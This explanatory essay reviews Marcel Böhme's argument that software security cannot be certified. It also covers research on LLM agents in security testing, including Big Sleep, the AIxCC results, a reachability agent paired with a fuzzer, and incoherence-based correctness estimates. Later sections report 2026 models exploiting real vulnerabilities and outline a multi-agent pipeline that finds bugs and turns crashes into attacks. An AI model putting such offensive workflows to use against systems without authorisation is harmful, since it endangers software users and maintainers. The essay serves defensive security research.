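None of these tools can certify that a program is secure, and Böhme argues that nothing can. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) sets out the full argument. His 2024 keynote at RAID, a research conference on attacks and intrusions, presented a shorter version based on two reasons. The magazine IEEE Security & Privacy printed the keynote in 2025.

Nobody knows every property that a secure system must have. Android's Markup tool, released in 2018, let users crop a picture but left the removed part in the file, so a shared photograph of a credit card could still contain the number the user had cropped out. The security requirement that cropping must delete data became obvious only after researchers reported the flaw in 2023.

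The other reason is the gap between the model that a tool analyses and the system that runs. Source code does not show what the compiler will do with it, and the compiled program does not show how the processor behaves. In 2023 researchers disclosed a bug in AMD's Zen 2 processors that leaked data between programs on the same machine, even across virtual machines. No analysis of the source code could have ruled this out. Fuzzing avoids part of the gap by running the real program, but it covers only the runs it generates. Suricata, a program that detects network intrusions, had been fuzzed for years when a manual audit found a division by zero in a single line.

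Böhme concludes that defenders should try to increase security rather than certify it. When an attack gets past a tool, they should find out exactly why the tool missed it, improve the tool against the most general version of that attack, and look for the next attack, for example by paying for bug reports. In the keynote, he says that raising a benchmark score from 99% to 100% does not show whether a tool will miss future attacks.

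The printed keynote does not discuss language models, so applying it to them is an inference. His group's work on detectors fits the pattern, since a patched function that a detector still flags is a counterexample to its benchmark score. The same work suggests that the general version of a failure may be much harder to fix in a learned model than in a static analyser. An engineer can add a rule to a static analyser, but when Risse and Böhme trained detectors on one kind of harmless edit, the detectors still failed on other kinds.

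Formal verification is the best case against Böhme's position. A machine-checked proof can exclude a whole class of bugs at once, which no collection of counterexamples can do. The proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, runs to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code. Böhme agrees that such proofs exclude large classes of flaws, and he counts seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert among the most secure systems ever built. But he argues that a proof covers only the properties and assumptions written into it. In 2013 researchers proved that seL4 keeps information confidential. The proof did not cover timing, and four years later Spectre appeared, an attack that infers secrets from small timing differences when a processor executes instructions ahead of time. Böhme would keep such proofs but make them part of a loop he calls meta verification, in which researchers prove the system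 secure, attack the real one, add whatever the proof left out, and prove it again.

This answers the claim that a proof settles whether a system is secure. Proofs and tests are still not equal, because seL4's proof continued to rule out buffer overflows after Spectre was discovered. Böhme's broader claim, that we must assume exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large system, rests on examples of successful attacks through each kind of gap. These examples justify caution but don't show that every such system has a flaw. The loop also has no rule for when to stop. If attackers find nothing for a month, the defender still has to judge how strongly that suggests the system is secure, as a tester does when a fuzzer has run for a week without a crash.

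## Late 2024 to 2026: bugs found by AI systems, and his response

In November 2024, the month of Google's report on generated fuzz drivers, another Google team announced that an agent called Big Sleep had found a memory error in the database SQLite. SQLite's developers fixed it before it reached an official release. Sapia and Böhme (2026) write in *Scaling Security Testing by Addressing the Reachability Gap* that the agent receives a description of a known vulnerability and looks for similar ones in the same code. Big Sleep's developers called the result highly experimental and thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective.

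The next big demonstration was the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human help on open-source C and Java projects in which the organisers had planted flaws. A system scored by submitting an input that triggered a flaw, and scored more for a working patch. Faster submissions earned more, and inaccurate ones lowered a system's score. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

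Böhme (2025) reposted the AIxCC results on Bluesky the day they came out, and later reposted the announcement of a keynote on AIxCC at ASE 2025, a software engineering conference whose programme he co-chaired. Neither repost shows what he thought of the results. He and Gaetano Sapia, a member of his group, published one criticism, which was that the organisers gave the teams fuzz drivers written by people. The systems therefore did not have to work out how to set up a program and get data to the code of interest, which Sapia and Böhme consider a central obstacle to automated testing.

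### An agent that prepares the way for a fuzzer

They call this obstacle the reachability gap. Their example is a feature of the web server nginx that inserts other files into pages that contain a special instruction. To test it, someone has to switch the feature on in the configuration file, put a suitable page in the right folder, start the server and request the page. A fuzz driver for this code alone would have to recreate much of the server around it.

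Böhme had already worked with Octavio Galland on "in-vivo" fuzzing, which needs no driver. When a running program reaches a chosen point, the fuzzer copies the process and tries mutated data in the copies, which keep the state the program has built up. But the program first has to reach that point, and Sapia and Böhme used an agent to get it there.

The agent receives the name of a target function, the source code and the call chains that lead to the function. It can edit configuration files, create other files that the program expects, and write a C program that interacts with the target in a virtual machine. After each attempt, it gets a list of the functions that ran. Once the target function has run, the researchers replay the attempt to find the system call through which the agent's data entered the program, such as the call that receives a network packet, and start the fuzzer there.

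Starting at that point also prevents many of the false reports that drivers cause. In-vivo fuzzing changes the data where it enters the program, so an oversized name meant for `store_name` has to get past the program's own checks before it can do harm. If the program still crashes, an outsider could probably have sent the same data. The researchers must tell the fuzzer how much data the receiving buffer can hold, or the fuzzer itself will cause an overflow.

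The system that won AIxCC, described in *ATLANTIS* (2025), includes a filter that needs less computation. It builds a graph of which functions call which, and rates each suspected flaw as certainly reachable, possibly reachable or unlikely to be reachable from a driver. This can remove reports about dead code before anyone runs the program. But a successful run proves that some input follows a chain of calls, which the graph alone does not. An agent that fails to reach a function has not shown that the function is unreachable.

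Sapia and Böhme first tested the agent without the fuzzer, on five functions in each of five programs. They chose the functions with the most complex branching, up to ten calls deep. The agent used GPT-4, and each attempt could cost at most $10. It reached 14 of the 25 functions: all five in dnsmasq (a server that assigns and looks up network addresses), four in nginx, three in ProFTPD (a file server), and one each in Janus (a server for video calls) and Btrfs (a file system in the Linux kernel). Ten of the 14 successes required something in addition to the right input, such as a changed configuration or an extra file.

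These totals combine two versions of the agent, one with coverage feedback and one with a debugger. On the four programs outside the kernel, each version reached ten of the 20 functions, and together they reached 13. With coverage feedback, a success cost between $0.52 and $3.13, but every failure used up the full $10, so the cost per function reached was nearly $12. The debugger helped little. The agent set breakpoints but never inspected a variable, and in three cases it reached the function without detecting this and continued until its budget ran out.

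Some failures came from the experiment's design. Janus accepts web requests, but the agent had to write its test program in C, and it spent much of its budget repairing a home-made web client. Others came from the model, which sometimes repeated nearly the same reasoning and code until the budget ran out. GPT-4 was already old when the paper appeared, so these failures are weak evidence about later models.

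The second experiment added the fuzzer and used 20 functions in each of four servers. This time the researchers chose functions that lead to the most complex code overall. Such functions tend to be easier to reach because they are closer to the program's entry point. After each success, the fuzzer ran for two hours.

| Program | Functions reached, of 20 | Lines covered by OSS-Fuzz drivers | Lines covered by agent and fuzzer | New flaws |
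|---|---|---|---|---|
| nginx | 14 | 12,619 | 23,644 | 0 |
| dnsmasq | 16 | 539 | 8,048 | 1 |
| lighttpd | 17 | 453 | 5,540 | 0 |
| mosquitto | 14 | 7,930 | 4,530 | 0 |

The flaw in dnsmasq was an out-of-bounds read, which can disclose data from memory. The maintainers confirmed and patched it.

One new flaw in four programs is not much evidence about bug finding. The evidence about setup is better, since the agent reached 61 of 80 functions from a default installation. It helped most where people had written few drivers, as with nginx and lighttpd, which had one each. The messaging server mosquitto had 23, and they covered more code than the agent's method did. The paper's claim that the method "consistently" covers more code than the drivers is therefore wrong for one of the four programs. The success rate is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers left out Janus after the agent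 did badly on it. The process was not fully automatic either, since the researchers chose the system calls and set the buffer limits by hand.

Sapia and Böhme conclude that language models can be "enablers" of deeper testing rather than direct finders of vulnerabilities. They reason that finding a bug is an open-ended task, while reaching a function is a limited one whose result a machine can check. That check could also serve as a reward for training better agents. They cite studies from 2024, including the Risse and Böhme tests of learned detectors, to show that models did badly when just given code and told to find the bug.

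### When generated programs agree

A test can reach faulty code and still miss the bug if nothing detects that the result is wrong. A memory error can cause a crash, but a program that calculates the wrong price usually keeps running. The problem grows as models write more code, because often nobody has a correct version to compare it with. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, including Sapia and Böhme, 2025) proposed comparing the model's programs with each other.

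Suppose a model writes two programs independently for the same task, and a tester runs both on an input drawn from typical use. The incoherence, I, is the probability that their outputs differ. The error, E, is the probability that one such program gives a wrong output. If the two outputs differ, at least one is wrong, and each is wrong with probability E, so

I ≤ 2E

If the programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the error is therefore at least 5%. This reasoning and the paper's claim that the method never raises a false alarm both depend on every input having exactly one right output. If a task says to sort customers by age but doesn't say how to order people of the same age, two correct programs can disagree.

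A tester who sees no disagreement can still put an upper bound on the incoherence, much as with residual risk. If the incoherence were at least ε, the chance of n independent trials without a disagreement would be at most (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.01, this falls below 5% at n = 299, so after 299 such trials the tester can say with 95% confidence that the incoherence is at most 1%. Each trial needs two new programs and a new input, so one task requires 598 programs.

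In the experiments, Valentin and colleagues used a cheaper version. They had each of 16 models write ten programs per task, then compared randomly chosen pairs of the ten on 1,000 inputs. With only ten programs, a run without disagreements is some evidence about those ten but much weaker evidence about what else the model might write. The tasks were short Python exercises from two popular benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval. For GPT-4o, the ten programs cost about two cents per task.

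Disagreement between a model's programs revealed errors in 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks where the programs contained any, averaged over the models. Ranking the models by how often their programs disagreed gave nearly the same order as ranking them against correct solutions, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. New benchmarks could therefore take less work to build, because nobody would have to write the solutions.

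But the inequality gives only a minimum for the error, so the figure of 1% after 299 trials limits disagreement, not error. If every program treats each year divisible by four as a leap year, they will all agree about 1900 and all be wrong. Shared mistakes like this were common in the experiments. When the ten programs showed no disagreement, the average error was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Böhme therefore described the paper too generously when he introduced it on Bluesky as a way to estimate how likely a generated program is to be correct.

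The method may also work less well for better models. Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus had the lowest error on HumanEval but also the lowest detection rates, 28% and 30%. For the small LLaMA 3 8B, disagreement revealed 92% of the tasks it got wrong. When a model gives nearly the same answer every time, there is little to compare. DeepSeek-Coder R1 was one exception, with a low error and a detection rate of 75%. More randomness in the model's output helps. Raising GPT-4o's temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection on MBPP from 54% to 81%.

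A program that gives the right output on every typical input may still be insecure, because an attacker doesn't choose typical inputs. Ten versions of `store_name` could all copy ordinary names correctly and all overflow on a name of 5,000 bytes. If the test inputs include no such name, the programs agree and the estimated error is zero. Other flaws don't affect the output at all. In *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, the printed version of his RAID keynote, Böhme (2025) gives the example of cryptographic code, which must take the same time whatever secret it processes. Two programs can return identical results and both reveal the secret through their timing.

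### The models of 2026

Sapia and Böhme had based their division of labour on the premise that models were poor at finding flaws directly. That premise became much weaker in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview first to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, so that they could start securing important systems before similar models became widely available. According to the Max Planck Society's *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity*, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 real vulnerabilities in a test, GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15. These figures measure the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, not to find them.

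By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, according to its public dashboard, as quoted by the security company Penligent. According to the dashboard, human triage and review limited the pace. The low number of patches doesn't show how many reports were wrong, because many may have been recent.

A search found no direct comments by Böhme on Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. The assessments in the Max Planck Society's article come from another security researcher, Thorsten Holz.

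Mathias Payer, a fuzzing researcher at EPFL in Lausanne, wrote in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post from April 2026, that models had made an "immense jump" in the previous three to four months. In 2025, by his account, people mostly had a chatbot read a file and write a report. This sometimes worked very well, but it usually produced reports that nobody could reproduce, and these flooded bug bounty programmes. Agents changed this because they can test whether a suspected bug is real.

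Payer describes a series of agents. The first reads the code file by file and typically produces hundreds of incomplete reports for a project. The second tries to reach each suspicious place in the running program, which removes many false reports. The third varies the input until it triggers the flaw, leaving a few confirmed crashes. He compares these stages to static analysis, symbolic execution and fuzzing. Another agent can turn crashes into attacks. Payer thinks agents currently give attackers an advantage, but he hopes automatic patching will help defenders.

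Payer's second agent does much the same job as Sapia and Böhme's. In both accounts, running the program makes a model's suspicion worth a developer's time. Sapia and Böhme leave the search for the bug to a fuzzer, while Payer has models choose the suspected bugs and trigger them as well. His post describes a workflow without measurements, but Anthropic's 1,596 reports make it hard to argue that models are useful only for preparation.

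Models have not made fuzzers obsolete either. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes a system under development at Poland's NASK Cybersecurity Center in which a model runs the fuzzing process, from analysing the code to generating the tests and classifying the results. The system's developers still count fuzzing among the most effective ways to find flaws, and want to remove the many hours of preparation each run requires.

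Böhme's most recent statement on how to judge such systems is his keynote at ICST, a software testing conference, on 19 May 2026. In its text, *Adversarial Benchmarking*, Böhme (2026) observes that the best models and agents now "go viral on a regular basis" because of their benchmark results. He mentions AIxCC once, for its $8.5 million in prizes, where he calls such competitions effective drivers of innovation. But he argues that a better score often does not show progress on the actual problem. Developers who check every change against the same benchmark end up fitting their tool to that benchmark, and some benchmarks use questions that have no answer, such as whether a function viewed in isolation is vulnerable.

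Code coverage, his example of an unreliable measure, is also used in his own work. With colleagues at Google, he had found that the fuzzer that covers the most code may be the worst at finding bugs. Bug counts have their own problem, because bugs are so rare that the count depends heavily on luck. A later study by his group found that coverage on one set of programs was often a better predictor than a bug count of how fuzzers would rank by bugs found on another set. The reachability agent's coverage gains are therefore useful evidence, but they don't establish how many flaws it would find.

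Böhme wants researchers to look for the conditions under which a tool stops working, and to report where each tool does well and badly. He also supports preregistration, in which reviewers accept a study's plan before anyone knows the results. He does not apply these proposals to the bug discoveries of 2026. A confirmed flaw in SQLite is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the flaw is real regardless of what the agent was trained on. But a list of confirmed flaws leaves out the ones the agent missed. AIxCC came closer to what he asks for, because the organisers planted the flaws and could count the misses.
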